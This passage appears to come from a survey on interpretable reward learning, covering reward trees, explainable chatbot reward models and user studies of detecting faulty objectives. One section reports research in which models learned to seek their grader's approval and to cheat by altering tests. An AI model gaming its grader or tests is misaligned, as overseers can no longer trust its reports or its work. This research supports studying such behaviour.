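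The program first uses the choices to score each path, giving higher scores to paths people preferred more often. It divides each path's score evenly among its time steps and gives each leaf the average score of the steps that fall into it. Suppose two paths take ten steps each. Path A scores 10 and has one step on wood, and path B scores 0 and has four. The leaf for wood gets (1 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 0.2, and the leaf for other floors gets (9 × 1 + 6 × 0) / 15 = 0.6. In the improved version, the program repeatedly adds the test that corrects the largest number of wrongly predicted choices, then removes tests that contribute too little.

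Dividing the score evenly is crude. Wood deserves its low reward here, but anything else common on bad routes also gets a low reward, even if it didn't make them bad.

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, use trees that can learn directly from images. Each test gives a probability of going left instead of a strict yes or no:

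p(x) = σ(β(x·w + b))

Here x is the input, w and b are learned numbers, β controls how decisive the test is, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reward is the average of all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each. Because small changes to w and b change this average smoothly, the program can adjust the whole tree at once, as it would a neural network, until the tree's predictions fit people's choices. After training, the agent can use either this soft average or a hard reward from the single most likely leaf, but a reader can trace only the hard reward back to a few tests.

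| Task | Best tree, soft | Best tree, hard | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (steps out of 200) | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| Grid of digits 0 to 3 (% of best possible) | 98 | 95 | 99.5 |
| Grid of digits 0 to 9 (% of best possible) | 97 | 93 | 98 |
| Breakout (points) | 29 | 17 | 49 |
| Beam Rider (points) | 95 | 64 | 255 |

The figures for CartPole and the two Atari games are averages of the middle half of the results. Using trees reduced performance slightly in the simple tasks and a lot in the Atari games, especially when the trees were in their readable, hard form. Bewley and colleagues, who used trees with strict tests, found smaller losses in three simulated aircraft tasks. On a scale where 0 is as good as training on the true reward and 1 is as bad as acting at random, agents trained on their improved trees scored between 0.04 and 0.12, compared with −0.03 to 0.01 for agents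 trained on neural networks. A later paper, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also found that trees with about 20 leaves came close to neural networks. Both aircraft papers used simulated preferences, and the later one leaves studies with real experts to future work.

### Faults that researchers read off the trees

The clearest example is CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The true reward was 1 point for each step on which the pole stayed nearly upright and the cart stayed within 2.4 units of the centre. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart went too far, so the tree learned the condition on the pole but not the one on the cart. Agents trained on the tree still balanced the pole for the full 200 steps, but Kalra and Brown could see that it had no clear test for the edge of the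 track. When they started the cart near the edge, these agents lasted about 8 steps, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on a neural-network reward failed there too, but the researchers found this out only by training and testing them.

Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment: the reward is wrong but the agent behaves well. They knew what to look for because they had written the true reward. A reader who had never thought about the edge of the track would find the short tree about keeping a pole upright sensible.

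The Beam Rider fault is easier to notice without knowing the true reward, because the tree's rewards were visibly odd. It gave a high reward when the player was about to hit an enemy ship and none just after the hit, when the screen flashes yellow. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently failed to distinguish the two events. Agents trained on it moved to one side of the screen and never fired. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with missing bricks, and Kalra and Brown found no sign that it detected the ball hitting a brick.

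These trees took some work to interpret. Each test in an Atari tree is a small neural network, so the researchers ranked game screens by how likely the test was to send them down the left branch, then looked for what the screens at each end of the ranking had in common. They found the tree for digits 0 to 9, which has 15 tests, hard to interpret even though they had designed the task.

Bewley and Lecue's trees use plainer tests. The researchers collected comparisons from 62 people, whose choices produced good rewards for two tasks and bad ones for two others. In one of the failures, a simulated car sometimes drove straight ahead even when its goal was behind it. The tree showed that the car got the most reward for being near the goal, but was also penalized for leaving a narrow strip in front of its starting position and sometimes rewarded for facing away from the goal. People had preferred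 runs that reached the goal. In most of those runs the goal was to the right, the direction the car always faced at the start, so the program had also learned to reward driving straight ahead. The researchers had already seen the failure when they used the tree to explain it.

Trees also let people check the evidence for a rule. In one aircraft task, Bewley and colleagues' tree had 17 leaves and correctly gave a low reward for flying below an altitude of 50. They traced this rule to 30 time steps in four flights and to 49 comparisons, all of which favoured the flight that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. The delivery robot's owners could do the same with a penalty for "floor damage" and find that every comparison behind it came from one hall. The aircraft tree missed the ideal distance from the other aircraft, which was 20. The lowest distance it tested for was 43.3, and only someone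 who knew the right figure would have noticed the problem.

### Rewards as code, and tests with people

Language models can now write a readable reward from demonstrations alone. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a model write several reward functions in Python, scores them by how well they separate an expert's states from other states, and has the model repair the best ones using examples they got wrong. In a set of maze tasks, eight expert runs per task were enough. Agents trained on a single reward covering many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for an older method that trains a neural network. The approach did worse on a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers, and Sapora and colleagues expect it to struggle with raw images.

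Code is readable only to people who can program, so everyone else would need a summary, which could mislead them just as a component's name can. The search also can't distinguish the hall reward from the wood reward if all its examples come from the old building.

For the reward models behind chatbots, *RewardExplainer* (2026) edits responses to test which qualities affect the score, while *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) builds the score from named qualities such as helpfulness.

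Related user studies don't settle whether people can read a learned reward. *ReShap* (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree and scenes from Ms. Pac-Man and asked which action the tree would choose. The tree described a policy rather than a reward, and participants had to follow its rules, not judge them. In the user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a real robot arm named the feature its learned reward had left unclear, and people responded with demonstrations. The researchers ensured that the arm always named the right feature, so participants never had to identify it themselves.

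Muslimani and colleagues asked reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions. When the practitioners saw only the functions, they averaged 65% success at picking the one that would produce better behaviour, and 55% of them did no better than chance. Several complained that the functions were hard to interpret. Success rose to 93% (p = 0.01) when they also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. Even experts who could read the functions benefited from a comparison with human judgements of behaviour.

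## Explaining the reward models used to train language models

To train a chatbot's reward model, developers usually start by collecting comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two answers, and picks the better one. The reward model is typically a language model altered to output a single number r(x, y) for an answer y. It learns from the annotators' choices in the same way as a program learns weights from choices between routes, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

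P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ turns a lead in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a 2-point lead gives 88%. After this training, the chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 points to both changes nothing. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* that a score has no clear meaning outside a comparison. A useful explanation therefore has to show why one answer scored higher than another.

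### Named attributes with weights

One solution is to score each answer on several named attributes and take a weighted sum of the scores. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this with a model called ArmoRM. It adds a layer to a trained reward model to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, small network uses only the prompt to set the weights, which are never negative and sum to 1. The weights change with the prompt, so safety can count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little in a maths problem.

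Most of the 19 scores were highly correlated with verbosity, so almost any weighted sum of them would have favoured long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues corrected each score by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity

Each λᵢ was chosen so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity across a reference set of answers. This removes the bias on average, but an individual answer may still score higher because it is long.

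ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The ordinary reward model it was built on scored 83.6, so making the reward more readable did not reduce its accuracy.

To see what such a model can reveal, suppose a user writes that antibiotics will clear up their cold and asks how many to take. One answer briefly explains that antibiotics don't work on colds. The other is longer, praises the user for acting early and suggests a dose.

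| Attribute | Weight | Accurate answer | Flattering answer | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 9 | 3 | −2.4 |
| Length | 0.1 | 2 | 6 | +0.4 |
| Agreeableness | 0.5 | 3 | 9 | +3.0 |
| Total | | 5.3 | 6.3 | +1.0 |

The flattering answer scores 1 point higher than the accurate one because of the weight on agreeableness. With the other two weights unchanged, the accurate answer would score higher if the weight on agreeableness were below one third.

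Most readers of this table could spot the fault and say which number to change. But suppose the designers had called the third attribute "helpfulness" because the people who rated answers for helpfulness gave agreeable ones high marks. The table would then seem to describe a sensible compromise between accuracy and helpfulness, just as "floor damage" made the hall reward sound sensible. If the weights depended on the prompt, as in ArmoRM, the table also wouldn't show how much agreeableness counts when somebody asks about investments.

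Later models change how the weights work. *Learning What Matters* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, shortens the explanation by keeping only the few attributes most relevant to each prompt and giving the rest a weight of zero. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a part specific to that user. A single set of weights can't show whether a preference is widespread or belongs to a minority with strong views.

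Other models have no named attributes to begin with. In a mixture-of-experts reward model, a router decides from the prompt how much weight to give each of several scoring units, called experts, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each expert does. The usual method is to look at the prompts on which an expert gets the most weight. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, object that this shows where an expert is used but not what it favours. They instead look for pairs of answers where the expert makes the most difference:

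c = (expert's weight) × |expert's score for A − expert's score for B|

A language model then summarizes what the ten pairs with the highest c have in common. On comparisons from Reddit, experts' choices matched the whole model's choice in 93% of the examples selected this way, compared with 62% for a model trained and interpreted by the usual method. But removing an expert reversed the model's choice in only about 7% of that expert's top examples, so even a correct description of one expert rarely explains a decision.

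### Written rubrics

Developers can also write down the criteria and use them directly as the reward. For the antibiotics question, a rubric might give 5 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat colds and 2 for listing symptoms that need a doctor, and subtract 3 for suggesting a dose. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the reward for a correct maths answer as a rubric with one criterion and a weight of 1.

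According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers use rubrics to train models on open-ended questions, where a program can't check the answer against a key. One system uses material from the web to compile a separate rubric for each question. Developers can also use rubrics alongside an answer key, for example to penalize faulty reasoning that reaches the right number.

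*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) says rubrics make the training signal more interpretable. This is clearly true for a single prompt, since a nurse could read the three criteria above and object to any of them. But a training run may use thousands of rubrics, and reading a few of them doesn't reveal the overall objective. For open-ended answers, another language model usually decides whether each criterion is met, and the rubric also doesn't show how that model decides.

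### Features inside the network

A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses the activity inside another network as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognizable idea. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model called SARM. They trained the autoencoder on activity from the middle layer of a language model, discarded the layers above it, and gave each feature a weight:

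r(x, y) = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ

Here zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its weight. The weights came from ordinary comparisons, so nobody had to rate answers on separate attributes. There were too many features to interpret by hand, so the language model GPT-4o wrote a description of each one from passages that activated it.

One feature, described as "harmful actions and advice", has a weight of −0.000877, and another, "ethical considerations", has a weight of +0.000706. But one of the three example passages for "ethical considerations" only invites the user to ask further questions, which chatbots do at the end of all kinds of answers. If the feature responds to such endings, the model may be rewarding politeness, even though the feature's description refers to ethics.

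SARM's features affect the score in a controllable way. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly changed. SARM also scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on a newer version of RewardBench (73.6 against 72.3). But its explanations are long, because the version based on an 8-billion-parameter model has about 65,000 features, and up to 192 of them contribute to each score.

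The descriptions are also unreliable. Wang, Mu and colleagues had a language model judge whether new examples fitted a feature's description, then compared its judgements with how active the feature was. The average correlation for SARM was 0.06 on one dataset and 0.16 on another, compared with 0.36 and 0.42 for their own descriptions of experts. They were testing a competitor's method and had trained it only once, but correlations this low suggest that people shouldn't rely on a SARM description without looking at examples.

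Other researchers use the technique for narrower purposes. *SAFER* (2025) searches an existing reward model for features related to safety and uses them to add or remove bad training data. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from a small set of features. Four of its ten most prominent features for a truthfulness test were directly related to whether a statement is correct, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks".

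### Edits that reverse the choice

Jiang and colleagues' method needs no access to the reward model's internals. It starts with a prompt and two answers that the reward model has scored differently. GPT-4o finds the words in each answer that relate to one of 15 attributes, such as correctness, harmlessness or verbosity, and rewrites the answer around them, making the higher-scoring answer worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring answer better. The reward model then scores the rewritten answers. A rewrite that reverses the model's preference is a counterfactual, like the altered paths used to explain an agent's reward. The other rewrites show what the preference did not depend on.

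The method found reversals for both answers in 69% and 80% of comparisons in two datasets of short answers, and in 33% in a dataset of long ones. Simpler ways of rewriting found them in at most 26%. Jiang and colleagues could partly check whether the results were right, because only one of their three reward models had been trained on a dataset about harmful requests. On that dataset, that model was the most sensitive to edits that made good answers harmful.

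The same model gave some odd scores. For a question about betting on dog fights, it correctly gave a higher score to an answer that avoided helping. But the score rose further when GPT-4o made that answer disrespectful to the user or added false information. Two larger reward models also gave higher scores to disrespectful versions.

In another example, two reward models both favoured an answer that refused to identify the owner of a phone number. Rewriting the refusal to be less assertive or less relevant was enough to reverse the first model's choice. The second model's choice reversed only when the rewrite made the answer less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's choice was better justified, which the original comparison couldn't have shown.

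These edits rarely change just one thing. Making an answer more informative usually makes it longer, so a reward for length can look like a reward for information. The list of 15 attributes also limits what the method can find.

### Principles recovered from the comparisons

A reward model can only learn what its training data contain, so some researchers explain the data instead. Constitutional AI trains language models with feedback based on written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this by starting with people's choices between outputs and looking for principles that would reproduce them. A language model suggests reasons for each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the same pairs of outputs,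 and the method keeps the principles that most often match people's choices.

To test whether the principles are informative, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in a set of comparisons. On new examples, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices when using its own judgement and 66% when following principles recovered from other reversed choices.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the differences between paired answers. The autoencoder learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model describes each feature, and the researchers discard descriptions that fail a test on new pairs. They then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. These features achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement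 over guessing, so a short, readable list captures much of what the reward model learns.

Both methods found preferences that few developers would have asked for. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare chatbots. PRISM and Community Alignment are collections of choices about conversations that touch on people's values.

| Quality of the answer | Data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
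| Overly long | Chatbot Arena, PRISM | Chosen 57% and 58% of the time |
| Numbered list | AlpacaEval, PRISM | Chosen 73% and 72% of the time |
| Headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19 points in win rate |
| Refuses the request | LMArena | −31 points |
| Optimistic, leaves out criticism | Community Alignment | +12 points |
| Emphasizes sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 points |

The first two rows come from Findeis and colleagues and the others from Movva and colleagues. The preference for overlong answers is modest, but in nearly every pair one answer was longer than it needed to be, so a reward model has many opportunities to learn this preference. The preference for optimistic answers without criticism is the closest to flattery. Movva and colleagues also cite earlier work that found training on human preferences can make models sycophantic, meaning they tell users what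 they want to hear.

The preference against refusals was the most dangerous, because LMArena visitors often voted for toxic content over a refusal. Relabelling those examples improved a reward model's results on a safety benchmark by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. This is one of the few cases where a readable description of preferences led directly to a correction, though it was made by researchers rather than users.

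Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles only correlate with annotators' choices and that several sets of principles may fit those choices equally well. For example, annotators may have chosen answers with numbered lists because those answers happened to be better organized, but a reward model could still learn to reward the numbering.

The choices may not express stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that for 18.6% of prompts, leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. A principle recovered from the full data might therefore present careless answers as values. Written principles don't remove the need for judgement either. Harvard SEAS's *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior* describes research on widely used safety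 datasets in which principles frequently conflicted and annotators often overrode them. Reward models and language models also applied the same principles very differently from people.

### Who tested the explanations

Most of these researchers did not test their explanations on readers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues reported benchmark scores for ArmoRM, Zhang and colleagues relied on benchmarks and GPT-4o's descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues used automatic measures and their own reading of examples. Findeis and colleagues tested their principles on language models. Some tools are meant only for developers. For example, *reward-lens* (2026) shows the layer of a reward model at which a preference between two answers emerges.

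Wang, Mu and colleagues asked five annotators to rate sets of examples and their descriptions, and the annotators rated Wang, Mu and colleagues' sets highest. Movva and colleagues showed 47 features to three machine-learning researchers, who judged all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. They also compared features with the explanations annotators had written for their own choices. A language model matched the explanation to at least one of the four features active for the pair being compared in 60% of cases, versus 33% for four random inactive features. That suggests the features reflect reasons people recognize, but it doesn't show that people could use them to judge a reward model.

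The largest study with lay users, *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), recruited 899 people through Prolific. Each made 20 choices, either between two films or between two ways of handling a moral dilemma. A program had already used a language model to find ten named dimensions for each topic, such as emotional depth for films. After every choice, about two thirds of the participants saw three inferences about their preferences in plain language. Some could only keep or remove each inference, while others could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The researchers then measured how much these corrections improved predictions of choices the program hadn't learned from.

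| Type of correction | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Five-level scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

People without special training can therefore read a learned preference model described in plain language and often improve it. But they preferred the summary based on their corrections in all four cases, including the one where the corrections didn't make predictions better.

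The participants were also checking a description of their own tastes, so they already knew the right answer. Readers of a chatbot's reward model lack that advantage because the model usually combines the choices of many strangers. Chatbot answers are also harder to summarize. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to chatbot answers, without participants, 15 named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between answers, whereas ten dimensions covered about 15% for films and for dilemmas.

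### What the trained model pursues

Suppose the developers of the antibiotics chatbot read the table of weights, lower the weight on agreeableness and retrain the chatbot, and it stops flattering users. It may now put accuracy first, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and produce that. The corrected table can't show which, because it describes the reward model equally well in both cases but doesn't describe what the chatbot learned.

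Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The promise-breaking experiment with OpenAI's o3 tested for it by giving copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader. The researchers first tried changing beliefs about one party at a time, but this didn't work because a model that learns that graders like a certain style of code may infer that users like it too. They therefore trained one copy on documents in which the grader and another party wanted opposite things, trained a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped, and compared the code the two copies wrote.

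They applied this to four snapshots from o3's training, using harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks. As training progressed, the models increasingly followed the grader instead of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. This growing influence was specific to the grader, since the results changed comparatively little when the documents set any two of the other parties against each other.

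The researchers also tested models that had learned to cheat by altering the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained them on coding tasks. On one measure of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models seem to have learned something broader than those methods.

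The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, not a reward model trained on comparisons of chatbot answers. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of grader, but these experiments don't measure how strongly ordinary chatbots seek reward in conversation.

If a chatbot does seek reward, a readable reward model would help people predict its behaviour when it believes that the reward model is grading it, but would be a poor guide when it believes that the grader has changed or that nobody is grading it. Publishing an explanation of the reward model could also affect later chatbots. Højmark and colleagues changed their models' behaviour by training them on documents about what graders reward, and the published explanation would be another such document. If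 it ended up in a later model's training data, a reward-seeking model could learn from it what to aim for.

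## Whether people can detect and correct a wrong objective

Researchers found the missing edge test in CartPole's reward tree and the votes for toxic chatbot answers by inspecting systems and data they knew well. To test whether other people can do the same, an experimenter has to give them an objective with a known fault and see whether they object.

### What a fair test needs

An experiment can test whether people detect a wrong objective by planting a fault in an agent's reward, explaining the reward to them and counting how many reject it. It also needs to count how many reject a sound reward, because some people may reject whatever they are shown. Suppose 50 people read an explanation of the delivery robot's faulty hall reward and 40 reject it, while another 50 read an explanation of the sound wood reward and 30 reject it. The hit rate (the share of people who reject the faulty objective)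 is 80%, but the false-alarm rate (the share who reject the sound one) is 60%. Most of these people would probably have rejected either objective. They made 60 correct judgements out of 100, only 10 more than random guessing would produce on average.

A second explanation might get a lower hit rate and still be the better one.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the faulty objective | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
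| Reject the sound objective | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Correct judgements | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.59 | 1.28 |
| Rejections that are right if one objective in ten is faulty | 13% | 36% |

Sensitivity is a standard measure of how well people tell two things apart, however suspicious they are in general:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. People who reject both objectives at the same rate get a d′ of 0, whether that rate is 10% or 90%.

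The last row shows why false alarms matter. If 10 of every 100 objectives are faulty, readers of the first explanation would reject 8 of the faulty ones and 54 of the 90 sound ones. If each rejection led to a complaint, only 8 of the 62 complaints would be justified, and a company would soon stop reading them.

The test also needs participants who know what the agent is for, since otherwise they can't judge whether its objective is wrong. If the aim is to test the explanation, the faulty agent should behave well in everything participants see, or they could reject it just by watching. The experimenter should also ask participants what is wrong, because someone might reject the hall reward only because half a point per unit of battery seems too low, and that would count as detecting the fault even though they hadn't found it.

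The experiments with reward bars and chosen demonstrations weren't designed this way. In the tank game, eight people mentioned the agent's excessive caution about harming friends, but nobody saw an agent without that fault, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare.

### Telling whether an update helped

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) comes closest to a fair test. It examines whether people can tell if an update has improved an agent, so the experiment included both helpful and harmful changes.

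The agent moved around a grid, picking up coloured balls on its way to a goal. Participants learned the true scoring, which was 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for stepping in lava and −0.1 for every step. The agent followed one of six policies, each trained on different weights for those five features. Some weightings penalised lava much less than others. Participants were therefore comparing agents with different objectives, but saw only their behaviour, not the weights.

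In each of five rounds, the participant watched the agent and corrected its moves. The program then picked a similar policy that best matched the corrections, and the participant decided whether to switch to it. Solomon and colleagues warned all participants that an update could make the agent worse. They recruited 308 people through Prolific and stated no requirement about AI training. They analysed 280 after excluding those who failed an attention check or gave no relevant corrections.

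Three of the four groups saw the old and new policies side by side before deciding whether to adopt the update. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The control group saw only a notice, and the program adopted every update for them.

When the new policy was worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the board with the largest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the familiar board were right 42.0% of the time (p = 0.0002), so they accepted a harmful update more often than not. The largest-difference group also did slightly better with updates that had helped, so they were telling good updates from bad ones more accurately, not just rejecting more of them.

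People who saw the familiar board did better only at recognizing improvements on that board, with 89.8% correct against 77.7%. Similarly, demonstrations in the delivery robot's old building are informative only about that building.

The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treated every choice as independent although each person made several. A more serious limitation is that the program found the most revealing board by comparing the two policies' scores under the true reward. Anyone who has the true reward can calculate which policy is better without asking people. Designers who don't have it would need another way to choose the board, such as looking for situations where the two policies act differently.

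After the last round, participants chose whether they or the agent would play for a cash bonus. The largest-difference group was the only one in which people who chose the agent had better agents than people who chose themselves (p = 0.006). Overall satisfaction with the explanations didn't differ significantly between groups. On one question, about seeing how their feedback had changed the agent, people rated the familiar board higher (5.06 against 4.55, p = 0.042), even though they accepted most of the harmful updates with that display.

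### Experts who write faulty rewards

The participants in Solomon and colleagues' study judged behaviour. Judging a written reward function is harder, and experts make mistakes even with ones they have written themselves. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to write a reward function for a very simple task. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research, and most were doctoral students.

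The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 point whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked, but 97% of participants wrote something more elaborate.

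Booth and colleagues computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward. Of these rewards, 83% led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners. In Rani and colleagues' comparison of goals and rewards, non-experts also got 47% of their rewards right, though on different tasks.

One expert's faulty reward looks quite sensible on paper.

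| State | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best plan under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the best state gets the most points and the worst state the fewest. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent happens not to get thirsty on the way. It earns about 2.7 points walking to the food and 10 points for ten steps of eating, then gets thirsty and loses 9 points walking back, for a total of 3.7 points over 28 steps. Staying at the water for 28 steps earns 8.4 points, or about 4.8 after allowing for occasional thirst.

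According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of the experts chose reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Understanding the problem didn't always help. One expert explained aloud why it is a mistake to give points for being hungry but not thirsty, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 points for that state. The function failed when food and water were far apart.

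These experts were designing rewards, not reviewing them, and they had only an hour and one task. But a reviewer who reads the four numbers as ratings of four states would make the same mistake as the designer and approve the faulty reward. Booth and colleagues note that earlier research found the same habit in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback. Muslimani and colleagues' practitioners, who struggled to pick the better of two written reward functions, may have had this difficulty too. An explanation that adds up the points for two whole runs, one at the water and one with trips to the food, would supply the calculation that most of the experts skipped.

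### Mistaken expectations

A reader can do all the sums correctly and still misjudge a reward because they are wrong about the environment. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can press one of two switches. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, after which the robot can do nothing more. Its supervisor wants the safe state but has confused the switches, so they reward the robot for pressing the wrong one.

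Mechergui and Sreedharan define a misspecified reward in terms of what the person expects. A person chooses a reward because they believe the resulting behaviour will reach certain states and avoid others. The reward is misspecified if some behaviour that is optimal for the real robot violates one of those expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the switches to prove that there may be no reward that both satisfies the person and works, because any reward that makes the robot press the correct switch looks wrong to this supervisor.

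In a detection test, the supervisor would approve the faulty reward and reject the sound one, and a clearer explanation of the reward would only make them more certain. They need to learn what each switch does. Describing the reward by its outcome would also help in many cases, since "1 point for ending up safe" is right whatever the supervisor believes about the switches. This isn't possible in the example because rewards are given for actions, and the robot takes no action after pressing a switch.

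Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent uses the reward a person wrote and the person's beliefs to work out which states the person might want it to reach or avoid, then asks questions about what remains unclear. They conclude that an agent shouldn't search for the one true reward behind the written one.

### Turning an objection into a correction

Detecting a fault in the reward is of little use unless it leads to a correction. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) presents REVEALE, a system for making such corrections. The agent explains its learned reward in a particular state, a reviewer accepts or rejects the explanation, and the system relearns the reward to fit that judgement.

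In one example, a self-driving car learns from drivers who always stop for a person walking dogs. The data contain no dogs without a person, so four reward functions fit equally well.

| Reward | The car should stop for |
|---|---|
| R1 | People |
| R2 | People with dogs |
| R3 | People or dogs |
| R4 | Any object, even a plastic bag |

The drivers meant R3, but the program happens to learn R2, so the car may not stop for a stray dog. To find a sign of this error without having to think of stray dogs, the reviewer can ask for an explanation of the familiar scene with a person and two dogs. The program then lists how much each feature contributes to the reward in that scene. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024) gives sample figures of 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other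 objects. The low figure for dogs suggests that the program has learned the wrong reward. If the reviewer rejects this explanation, the program draws another reward that fits the data, such as R3, and explains that one. The reviewer picks the explanation closer to what they had in mind.

The program then updates the probability of every candidate reward R:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) × P(D | R) × P(R)

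D is the driving data and C is the reviewer's feedback. When the reward R is a weighted sum of features, P(C | R) is the same for every R that fits all the reviewer's answers and 0 for the rest. R fits an answer if its explanation is more similar to the one the reviewer preferred than to the one they rejected.

Each answer about a random pair of explanations removes half of the remaining candidate rewards on average, so seven answers are enough to remove 99%. Mahmud and colleagues also prove that a single exact explanation from the reviewer would be enough to identify the correct reward. But for a weighted sum, the exact explanation is the list of weights, and a reviewer who could write it down would not need the system.

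REVEALE was tested on five simulated tasks. The figures are the average rewards that agents earned in new situations after the program had learned from rankings of explanations.

| Task | No explanations | Signed explanations | Unsigned explanations | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
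| Plan a safe route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Signed explanations show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, while unsigned ones, such as saliency maps, show only how much it matters. When the feature was dogs, correct feedback on unsigned explanations made the agent perform far worse than no feedback did, because the agent learned that dogs were important but not whether to stop for them.

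The water task has the same fault as the hall reward. In the training data, the water was always in the same places, so the program couldn't distinguish a penalty for water from a penalty for those places, and more data from the same source didn't help. An explanation can show which penalty the program learned without a test outside the training environment. The delivery robot's owners could ask about a step on the old hall's wooden floor and read that the hall accounts for the whole penalty and the wood for none. This works only if the explanation lists wood as a feature and the owners realize that the figures are wrong even though the robot is behaving well.

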